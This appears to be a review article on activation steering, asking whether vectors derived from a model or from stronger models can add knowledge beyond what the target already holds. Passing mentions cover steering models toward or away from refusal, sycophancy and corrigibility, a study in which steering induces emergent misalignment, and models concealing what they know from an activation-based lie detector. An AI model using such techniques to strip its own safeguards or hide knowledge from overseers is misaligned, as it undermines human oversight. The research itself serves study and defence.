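# Can a language model be steered beyond its own knowledge? Self-derived steering vectors and vectors from stronger models

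## What a steering vector is and where it comes from

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a steering vector to the numbers the model computes while it runs. The model's weights, which are set during training, and the prompt stay the same. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a direction inside the model, such as towards flattery or answering in French. Researchers have used these vectors to make models more truthful, to make them refuse more or fewer requests, and to make them bring up weddings in unrelated conversations. Most steering vectors come from the same model they steer, which raises the question of whether they can take a model beyond what it already knows or only bring out knowledge it had but did not use.

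### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model begins by replacing each token with a long list of numbers. Each layer takes that list as input, computes something from it and adds the result back on. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the computation this way and call the running total the residual stream. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, according to Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*

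A layer works in two steps. Attention brings in information from the token itself and from the tokens before it. A small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's list on its own. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write this as

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

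After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Both steps are additions, so a researcher can make one more by adding a vector to the activation at, say, layer 13. Every later layer then works from the altered activation. The change also affects later tokens, because attention carries information forward from earlier ones. Zhu and Zhu steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, on four models and five tasks. Steering just that one token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less harm to the model's general abilities.

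It is a little surprising that steering works. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) points out that in most computer programs, adding values to loosely chosen places in memory would produce nonsense. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis may well be false in general, but *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering needs only a weaker version, with roughly linear structure in enough places for an intervention to have a predictable effect.

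### The recipe

The commonest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Take one set of texts that show a trait and another set that do not. Run the model on both, record the activations at a chosen layer, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $H^+$ holds the activations from texts with the trait and $H^-$ those from texts without it. The researcher chooses $\alpha$, the strength of the push, by trial and error.

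Suppose a model had only three numbers per token. Texts with the trait give a mean activation of $(2.0, 0.5, 1.0)$ and texts without it give $(0.5, 0.5, 0.0)$. Subtracting gives $v = (1.5, 0, 1.0)$. The middle entry is zero because the two sets agree there on average: whatever they share cancels out. Now take an activation $h = (1, 1, 1)$ from some new text and steer with $\alpha = 2$:

$$h' = (1, 1, 1) + 2\,(1.5,\, 0,\, 1.0) = (4, 1, 3).$$

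A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait; with $\alpha = -1$ the same activation becomes $(-0.5, 1, 0)$.

The push in this example is about 3.6 units long, more than twice the length of the activation it is added to, which is about 1.7 units. Raj reports this ratio for each intervention because the typical size of an activation varies with the layer and the model, so $\alpha$ is hard to interpret on its own. If the push is too strong, the text the model generates gets worse.

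A steering vector isolates a behaviour only to the extent that everything else cancels when the activations are subtracted. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of prompts designed to cancel as much as possible. Both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the second with the letter of the alternative. The researchers record the activation at that letter. Only the final letter differs within a pair, so the topic and wording cancel. If "A" is always the answer with the trait, though, the difference between the letters stays in the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore shuffled which letter went with the trait in *Analysing the Generalisation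 and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, but found that models were often still easier to steer towards one letter than the other.

### How the method arose

Nishant Subramani, whose retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) covers the early years, began this work in 2019 with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before transformers. Subramani, Suresh and Peters introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), using it for a vector that makes a model produce one exact sentence. The term later took on a looser sense, a direction towards some concept. Working with OpenAI's small GPT-2, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the frozen model produced the chosen sentence. This method reproduced sentences almost perfectly. To change sentiment, they subtracted the average vector of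 100 negative Yelp sentences from the average of 100 positive ones. Adding 1.5 times the difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". Steering towards negative sentiment at the same strength produced repetitive text about bitter taste.

Turner and colleagues computed steering vectors without gradient descent. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other, and added the result to the activations of a new prompt. With a vector built from "weddings" and a blank space, GPT-2-XL went from writing about weddings roughly 2% of the time to over 90% at the best layer. They attributed this to an "elicitation overhang", meaning that models have abilities nobody knows how to bring out. They doubted that the method could teach a model a new skill.

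In the same year, Li and colleagues developed a similar method for truthfulness. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a classifier (a probe) on the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, to tell true answers from false ones. On LLaMA-7B, an early model in Meta's Llama series, the best probe was right 83.3% of the time, and they put the gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers at 40%. They then shifted the outputs of the 48 most informative heads in the direction associated with true answers. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, this raised a combined score for true and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also compared directions on plain LLaMA-7B, which scored 30.5% without steering. A random direction gave 31.2%, the probe's direction 34.8%,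 and the difference in means 42.3%.

Panickssery and colleagues combined these earlier ideas in contrastive activation addition, the version most later work starts from. They derived one vector from hundreds of paired examples and added it at every position after the prompt. They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational model, and found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 7B version. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the 13B model gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.57. A written instruction raised that to 0.79, the vector to 0.83, and both together to 0.93. For sycophancy, the average fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have risen. Tan and colleagues later examined individual questions across 40 datasets and found worse results than the averages had suggested. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite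 of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the weights), adds little computation at run time and can be combined with prompts, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). But prompting also takes few resources, and it is harder to outperform than fine-tuning.

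*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard comparison of steering methods. It tests how well each method makes two of Google's Gemma-2 models work 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, one at a time into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741 depending on the variety, and the difference in means scored 0.239.

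Trained vectors have since closed much of that distance. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained vectors on preferences between responses. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so it trained vectors to imitate a prompt and let their strength vary from token to token. Their scores and the earlier ones, all for concepts drawn from layer 20, compare as follows.

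| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained on example responses (ReFT-r1), one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained on preferences (RePS), one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate a prompt, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Varying-strength vectors trained to imitate a prompt, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
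| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On the 9B model, the constant vector scores nearly three times as high as the difference in means. Both methods apply the same formula, $h + \alpha v$, in a single layer, and differ only in where $v$ comes from.

Prompting still does better in other respects. On formatting instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte's best method reached 71.9% on Gemma-2 9B, while a prompt reached 85.7%. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods and also measured side effects on fluency, general ability and safety. No activation method produced a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. On the 2B model, the varying-strength vectors raised the concept score by 1.31 points, against 0.96 for a prompt, but lowered relevance by 0.48 points, against 0.11. Using contrastive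 activation addition, Raj chose settings that kept benchmark losses within a fixed limit, then checked them on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings stayed within it, and with three points, 72.7% did.

### What a vector may change

Most of these comparisons measure whether a concept or manner appears in the text, which is a change in disposition or style. Steering vectors are most often used for such changes. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), for example, covers 50 behaviours, from surface formatting to deep personality traits. A model that flatters its user can generally write the unflattering answer too, and the vector changes how likely each answer is.

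Researchers can also steer a model to use a skill, which is something it does with whatever material it gets, such as translating a sentence or working a sum step by step. Ostermann and colleagues point to "function vectors", which make a model perform a particular task when researchers insert them while it processes unrelated text, and to vectors that reproduce behaviour induced by reinforcement learning (training on rewards). If the model could already do the task under some other prompt, the vector has activated an existing skill.

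A fact is different again because it has content of its own. For a model to give the right date for a treaty it has no knowledge of, something has to supply the date. Turner and colleagues cite a 2023 method that edits facts through activations by inserting a learned encoding of the fact. A fixed vector is the same for every question, so it has no such content matched to each one, and it is hard to see how it could hold the answers to a whole exam.

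A higher score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a steering vector has given a model new knowledge. Li and colleagues applied their truthfulness directions, unchanged, to LLaMA-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. But those directions were learned from TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, so they are unlikely to have taught the model law or chemistry. Li and colleagues suspect that the gain was larger on MMLU than on other tests because its questions are similar in form to TruthfulQA's.

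### Where a vector may come from

A difference-in-means vector is self-derived because it is computed entirely from the activations of the model it will steer. Directions from probes and sparse autoencoders are also self-derived. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into thousands of separate features. However, the texts used to produce the activations can come from another model. In AxBench, all the activations came from the Gemma model under test, but GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the half of the texts that expressed each concept. Gemma wrote the other half, which did not express the concept.

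A vector can also come from training against an outside signal. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only the vector so that the steered model gives a higher probability to certain texts, prefers one response to another, or earns more reward. The vector therefore reflects the source of those texts or judgements. Training alone does not guarantee effective steering. The simplest trained method in AxBench, which maximises the probability of the example responses, scored 0.026 on average, far below the difference in means. Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors fall between the two origins because they are trained to reproduce the same model's activations under a prompt.

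The remaining source is another model's activations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a model and a copy of it fine-tuned on narrow data, runs both on identical prompts, and averages the difference at each layer:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i) - h_\ell^{\text{base}}(x_i)\Big).$$

This method runs the same text through two copies of a model, whereas the usual recipe runs different texts through one model. The subtraction makes sense because the two copies share an architecture and most of their training. Unrelated models can differ even in the length of their vectors. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B uses 3,584, so a vector from one can't be added to the other without an alignment map, a function that translates between the two spaces. Unrelated models with vectors of equal length would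 still need a map, because training doesn't make the seventeenth number in one model represent the same thing as the seventeenth in another.

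## The argument that a model cannot steer itself beyond its own knowledge

Taking a vector from an unrelated model requires an alignment map, so there should be some reason to go to the trouble. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTSTEER*, give one. When researchers compute vectors from the model they are steering, the method remains "constrained by the inherent knowledge of the LLM" (large language model), which may lack the expertise a task needs. Their remedy is to take vectors from a specialist or larger model, the source, and translate them into the model they want to improve, the target. The argument runs roughly as follows:

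1. Researchers compute most steering vectors from the target itself.
2. A vector computed from a model contains nothing beyond what that model knows.
3. For some tasks, the target does not know enough.
4. Other models do know enough, and vectors computed from them carry that knowledge.
5. The target can use knowledge that arrives in a vector.

Conclusion: for those tasks, steering vectors should come from stronger models.

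Premise 5 is implicit in the paper, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The introduction describes the limit in terms of a model's knowledge, but in the discussion of results Wang and colleagues describe earlier methods as limited by a model's "inherent capabilities". The difference matters because a vector that improved a model's reasoning would raise its score without adding any facts.

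### Three claims in one

The knowledge limit can mean at least three things, and different results would refute them.

- (a) The source limit: a vector cannot contain more than the model it came from. A self-derived vector would refute this if it let a model answer questions that the model fails under every prompt, and whose answers no probe can find in its activations.
- (b) The elicitation limit: any added vector, whatever its origin, only brings out what the target can already do. A vector from anywhere would refute this if it gave the target a fact or skill that the target demonstrably lacked.
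- (c) The capacity limit: the target's own size and training restrict what it can do with a vector. If weak models used the information in a vector as well as strong models did, on hard tasks as well as easy ones, this would be false.

Only the source limit gives a reason to prefer outside vectors. If the elicitation limit holds, premise 5 is false, and a specialist's vector is no more able to add knowledge than the target's own. The specialist's vector could still work better, because it may be a cleaner direction towards something the target has but does not use. That would improve elicitation without transferring knowledge.

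On FPB, a financial benchmark, Wang and colleagues' target model scored 76.23 and the finance specialist scored 64.34, yet the specialist's vector raised the target to 78.40. They conclude that steering uncovers additional knowledge. The specialist may have known some answers that the target missed, but its much lower score makes it an unlikely source of additional knowledge.

The capacity limit is compatible with either of the others. Wang and colleagues report larger gains in smaller Llama models, and suggest that small models can store less knowledge and so benefit more from outside help. They may be right, but a small model may also be less able to use that help.

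### One medical question

Suppose an exam asks which enzyme people with Gaucher disease lack, and offers hexosaminidase A, glucocerebrosidase, alpha-galactosidase A and sphingomyelinase as choices. The answer is glucocerebrosidase. A medical model has learned this, but a small general model has not.

A researcher now computes a vector from the medical model by subtracting its average activation on unrelated texts from its average on thousands of medical ones. Averaging preserves what the medical texts have in common. The link between one disease and one enzyme appears in very few of them, so the average retains hardly any of it, and the vector points towards medicine in general. Adding the vector may make the small model treat the question more like one from a medical exam, but it doesn't supply the information needed to pick glucocerebrosidase, so if the model guesses, it will be right about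 a quarter of the time.

The researcher could instead build a vector that pushes towards glucocerebrosidase, and the small model would then get the question right. But the next question might be about Fabry disease, where the missing enzyme is alpha-galactosidase A, and the same push would produce a wrong answer. *Activation Flow* (2026) similarly reports that a shift fitted to one multiple-choice item generally does not transfer to new items. To get both questions right, the vector would have to change with the question, and choosing the right vector would require knowing the answers.

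The medical model's vector could help if the small model had learned the link but ranked glucocerebrosidase second. Steering towards medicine might then be enough to put the enzyme first. But a vector from the small model itself might then work just as well.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) reports something close to this experiment, using facts that no model could know in advance, such as the name of a user's dog. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, were given "My dog's name is Pepper" followed by a few ordinary remarks. Jumle stored the change that the sentence caused in the late layers and added it back in a later conversation. With the sentence in the prompt, the models used such facts properly in 96–98% of replies. With the stored vector, the best rates were 15% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. Doubling the vector's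 strength mostly produced loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". On yes/no questions, such as whether the dog's name is Pepper, the vector never did better than chance.

According to Jumle, when a fact is in the prompt, attention looks it up afresh for each question. A stored vector is a fixed average of the effects of those lookups, so it keeps only what is the same for every question. For a name, that is little more than the word itself. Limited capacity does not seem to have been the obstacle, since both models easily used the facts from the prompt and the larger one did no better with the vector.

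Still, the vector carried some information, since Jumle's control vectors, including random ones, never produced the right name. A model's activations depend on its input text as well as its weights, so even a self-derived vector can carry a fact that the model never learned. Premise 2 is therefore too strong if "what that model knows" means what its weights store.

### Testing the elicitation limit

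Whenever a vector makes a model do something new, a defender of the elicitation limit can reply that the ability must have been latent, which makes the limit true by definition. A fair test needs a task that the target model cannot have learned.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, built one. They gave a tiny neural network random weights, so that it turned any four integers into four others by an arbitrary rule, and asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to predict its outputs. Only 0.1% of the model's answers even had the right format. With 128 worked examples in the prompt, its errors were still slightly larger than if it had given the average output every time. They then used gradient descent on labelled examples to train a single vector, which they added at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt. They measured success by the share of variance explained,

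$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{average}}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{model}}$ is the total squared error of the model's predictions, and $E_{\text{average}}$ is the total squared error from predicting the average output every time. Perfect predictions would score 1. The steered model scored 0.39, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula and 0.92 for a copy of the model fine-tuned on the task.

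So a fixed vector can give a model part of a rule it had no way of knowing, and the elicitation limit is false in its strict form. But the partial rule was brittle. $R^2$ fell to 0.11 when Dubiński and colleagues added 0.5 to every input, and to −0.13, worse than always giving the average, when they wrote the numbers out as English words. They had also trained the vector directly on the right answers, which makes it very different from a vector made by averaging a specialist's activations over medical texts. The elicitation limit remains a reasonable default for vectors made by averaging.

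### The elicitation overhang

The idea that steering brings out abilities a model already has is older than the argument for outside vectors. Turner and colleagues started from prompting when they proposed the elicitation overhang. Telling a model to think step by step, or showing it a few solved examples, can raise its scores a great deal, and they wrote that these techniques do not supply "extra task-relevant information". The model must therefore have had the ability already, and it may have others that nobody knows how to bring out. Their remark concerns prompts, so it does not settle what a vector can supply.

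They did suspect that vectors could elicit more than prompts can. Their example is a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may be able to write eloquent mathematics, but perhaps no prompt will get it to, because nothing in its training text was both eloquent and mathematical. A vector might succeed by activating both abilities at once, though it would still be using only abilities the model already had.

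### Knowledge that a model has and does not use

A self-derived vector can be useful even if the source limit is true, because models often fail to use what they know. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe an extreme case. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. Yet a probe on the model's activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data. Even the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them correctly 89% of the time. The model still always answered "yes" because its scores for "yes" were consistently too high.

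Correcting that gap with one constant, the same for every question, raised accuracy to 81%. The constant contained no logic, so a fixed vector could repair this sort of fault. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mostly by causing the same shift, which fits Turner and colleagues' view of what such examples do.

For facts, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of pairs, each made of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, in which the right one gets the higher score:

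$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of such pairs. If a question has one right answer and four wrong ones, a model that scores the right answer above three of the wrong ones has $K_q = 0.75$. $K_q$ measures the knowledge the model expresses when $S$ comes from its output probabilities, and the knowledge in its activations when $S$ comes from a probe. Over about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, $K_q$ was on average 40% higher with the probe than with output probabilities for three models, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

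Other studies find less hidden knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted whether an answer was correct better than features of the prompt did, but by at most about three percentage points. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe added almost no information beyond the output scores of an 8B model. That makes the knowledge less hidden, but there is still knowledge to elicit from a model that ranks the answers correctly and then gives the wrong one.

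In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and could recall them. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it in both directions. Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion weights and 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98%, but could not directly recall 26–34%. Letting models of this kind think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall, and 5–20% of those they had not stored. Better elicitation might therefore fix most of the largest models' factual errors. Wang and colleagues' target models had 1 to 8 billion weights, so many facts are probably missing from them.

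Before steering, a researcher could check whether the target model already knows the answers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a test that shows a model a question with candidate answers and reads from its activations which one it recognises as correct. Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 when models concealed what they knew. When unlearning had removed the knowledge, it fell to the level found for questions the models had never known the answers to. If a target recognised the right answers before steering, elicitation would be the natural explanation of any gain. If its recognition were at chance, the case for transfer would be much stronger.

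Failed steering doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, vectors for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie scored 51.4, while a prompt got Llama 3.1 8B to 89.1 on the same behaviours. The paper suggests that steering struggles to "inject" knowledge, but the prompted score shows that the model already had the biographical knowledge and the vectors failed to bring it out.

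### Why not just train the model?

If steering mostly elicits what a model already knows, direct training may seem like the better tool. Nina Panickssery, who led the work on contrastive activation addition, has said that adjusting a trained model's activations by hand seems naive when one could find better data or change the reward and train for the desired behaviour. But Panickssery also gave a reason to continue, which is that a model develops its own concepts during training, and some changes may be easiest to express in those concepts, particularly when nobody knows in advance how to put them into a prompt or a training set. This reason favours self-derived vectors, since a vector from another model has to be translated first.

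Training can also have much the same effect as steering. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where fine-tuned models draw surprisingly broad conclusions from facts scattered through their training data. In many of these cases, fine-tuning with LoRA had essentially added one constant vector that pushed the model towards a general concept, and a steering vector trained from scratch had the same effect.

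More often, training achieves more than steering. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured how often a model followed the text in its prompt across 137 items. The rate was 0.467 without intervention, 0.584 with steering along a direction already present in the model, and 0.759 after training on preferences. Steering therefore achieved 40% of the gain from training.

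## Theory: what adding a vector to a network can and cannot achieve

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to each input, whereas steering adds the same vector for every input. The simplest theoretical argument that steering is limited starts from this difference. Researchers have also proved more formal results, some of which seem to imply that adding a fixed vector can do very little, and others that it can do almost anything.

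### The fixed-vector argument

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ at one layer. For a question $q$, the steered model computes

$$f_v(q) = G\big(h(q) + \alpha v\big),$$

where $h(q)$ is the activation the target has computed by that layer and $G$ stands for all the later layers. The target's weights determine both $h$ and $G$, and $v$ is the same for every question. So if the steered model gives different answers about Gaucher disease and Fabry disease, the target must have computed the difference.

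The same vector can change different answers by different amounts, because its effect depends on the activation and on the later layers, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. For example, suppose a unit outputs zero until its input passes 3, and then outputs the excess. Inputs of 1, 2 and 4 give outputs of 0, 0 and 1. Adding 2 to each input changes the outputs to 0, 1 and 3, which are increases of 0, 1 and 2. A vector can therefore correct one answer without changing another, but only if the target model already computes something that separates the two questions.

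This argument does not apply to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change an activation differently depending on the question. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) recovered the behaviour of fine-tuned models with adjustments that were a linear function of the current activation instead of a constant.

The argument has a loophole. A vector could hold the answers to all the questions at once and leave the target to pick the right one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, constructed a transformer that works like this. It reads one vector followed by a one-token question. Suppose there are four tokens, and the right answers to questions 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 3, 1, 4 and 2. The vector is then

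$$s = \left(\tfrac{3}{4},\ \tfrac{1}{4},\ \tfrac{4}{4},\ \tfrac{2}{4}\right).$$

For question 3, the network looks up the third entry and outputs token 4. A different vector would supply a different table of answers without changing the weights. But Petrov and colleagues had to choose the weights to make the network use the vector as a table, and they note that ordinary transformers do not do this. They add that anyone who already had such a table would not need a learning algorithm.

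### How much a vector can hold

The vector's capacity also limits how large a table of answers it can hold. For Llama 3.1 8B, the simplest estimate of this capacity counts 16 bits for each number in the vector. A more realistic estimate uses a measured storage rate, because models store less than 16 bits of information per number.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The last column below applies the rate of 3.6 bits per weight to the model and, more speculatively, to steering vectors.

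| | Numbers | At 16 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes | 1.8 kilobytes |
| A vector at each of 32 layers | 131,072 | 262 kilobytes | 59 kilobytes |
| All the model's weights | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | 3.6 gigabytes |

On either estimate, the weights hold about two million times as much information as one vector and 61,000 times as much as all 32. The absolute figures are much less certain than these ratios. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most seven million weights, and the number of bits per weight depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 in another family of small transformers, which would give an 8B model a capacity of about 0.8 gigabytes.

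If a specialist model's medical knowledge takes up even a thousandth of its weights, it is far too large to fit in a vector. A vector does have room for the answers to a whole exam, since choosing one of four options takes two bits and 1.8 kilobytes would hold more than 7,000 answers. The harder problem is that there is no reason to expect the target model to have learned to look up answers in a vector.

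### What a prefix cannot teach

Petrov and colleagues' main result concerns prefix-tuning, a close relative of steering. In prefix-tuning, researchers learn a few vectors and place them before the input at every layer, where the input's tokens can attend to them as if they were earlier text. Let $t$ be what an attention head would have returned for a token without the prefix. With a prefix of one vector, it returns

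$$t' = (1 - a)\,t + a\,c.$$

Here $a$ is the share of the token's attention that goes to the prefix, and $c$ is a direction that depends only on the prefix and the model's weights. The input can change the size of the shift but not its direction.

The prefix also leaves the proportions of attention within the input unchanged. If a token gave 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, and the prefix takes half of the total, the two words get 30% and 20%. This holds only within a layer, because the altered outputs can shift attention in later layers.

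A similar calculation shows what a steering vector does to attention. Ignoring normalisation and the encoding of positions, token $i$ gives token $j$ a score of $h_i^\top H h_j$, where the matrix $H$ comes from the model's weights. Adding $v$ to every token changes the score to

$$(h_i + v)^\top H (h_j + v) = h_i^\top H h_j + v^\top H h_j + \big(h_i^\top H v + v^\top H v\big).$$

The terms in brackets are the same for every $j$, so they cancel, because attention depends only on the differences between scores. The remaining new term, $v^\top H h_j$, depends on the token that receives attention, not on the token that gives it. For instance, a steering vector could make every token attend more to numbers, but in that layer it could not make different tokens attend more to different things. Petrov and colleagues found much the same restriction when they worked out how a prefix affects the next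 layer. Fine-tuning can change $H$ itself, and therefore which tokens attend to which.

They then tested prefixes on tiny transformers. One had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning it to sort them into descending order gave 85% accuracy, but using a prefix instead gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

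Another model had learned to sort digits in either direction and to add one or two to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which of these four tasks to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on any chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Prefixes could also combine skills, as when a deeper model with the same training reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one, a task that was not in its training.

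But the deeper model scored only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. The number of trainable values was not the obstacle, because in a four-layer model LoRA reached 92% on this task with exactly as many trainable values as a prefix that scored 0%.

These results fit the elicitation limit well, because the prefixes selected or combined skills that the models already had. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far this applies to large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the explanation. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns considerably but still performed badly, so fixed attention may not be what limits them.

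Other limits come from what a model has learned to expect. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model that has learned to predict flips of coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If every coin instead landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, an ideal predictor would start out expecting only those two values. No series of flips in the prompt would give the model that starting point, because flips can only narrow an even spread towards a single peak. Learned vectors placed before the input improved the model's predictions but did not make them optimal.

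*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples that share a token and proves that no learned prompt can make a fixed single-layer transformer memorise both, given certain assumptions about its weights.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

Prefixes are only relatives of steering vectors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled steering itself, using vectors from contrastive activation addition. They treat a model as holding beliefs about which concept applies, such as whether it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt are evidence for a concept, and steering changes how probable the concept was to begin with. In their model, the log odds of a concept are

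$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{k},$$

where $m$ is the strength of steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is the model's starting point. The constants $a$, $\gamma$ and $k$ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. With $k$ below 1, each further example counts for less.

With invented values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds without steering, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$. If steering contributes $a\,m = 2$, it needs only four.

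The formula follows from the assumptions that the model represents each concept as a direction and that different concepts interfere little with one another. A given push along a concept's direction then adds the same amount to the concept's log odds whatever the input. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They showed the model up to 128 examples, then asked whether it would say various things. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The relationship did not hold at high strengths.

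The formula implies that steering cannot bring out a concept whose probability is zero, because its log odds are minus infinity and no finite push can change that. A concept with a probability of 1% has log odds of about −4.6, so a push of 4.6 brings it to 50%. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that something like this limit may explain why steering had no clear effect on some models, although a faulty vector or a concept stored non-linearly would also explain it.

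However, the limit is more an assumption of this theory than a finding. In the theory, pretraining fixes the set of concepts, and steering can change only the weight each concept gets. The experiments could not have contradicted this, because Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that a capable model could already produce accurately.

### Networks that a suitable vector can make compute anything

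The opposing results are universal approximation theorems, which show that adjusting some part of a network can make it approximate any function in a large class as closely as desired. The classical theorems allow changes to all the weights, while the theorems below keep the weights fixed and allow changes only to the biases or the prompt.

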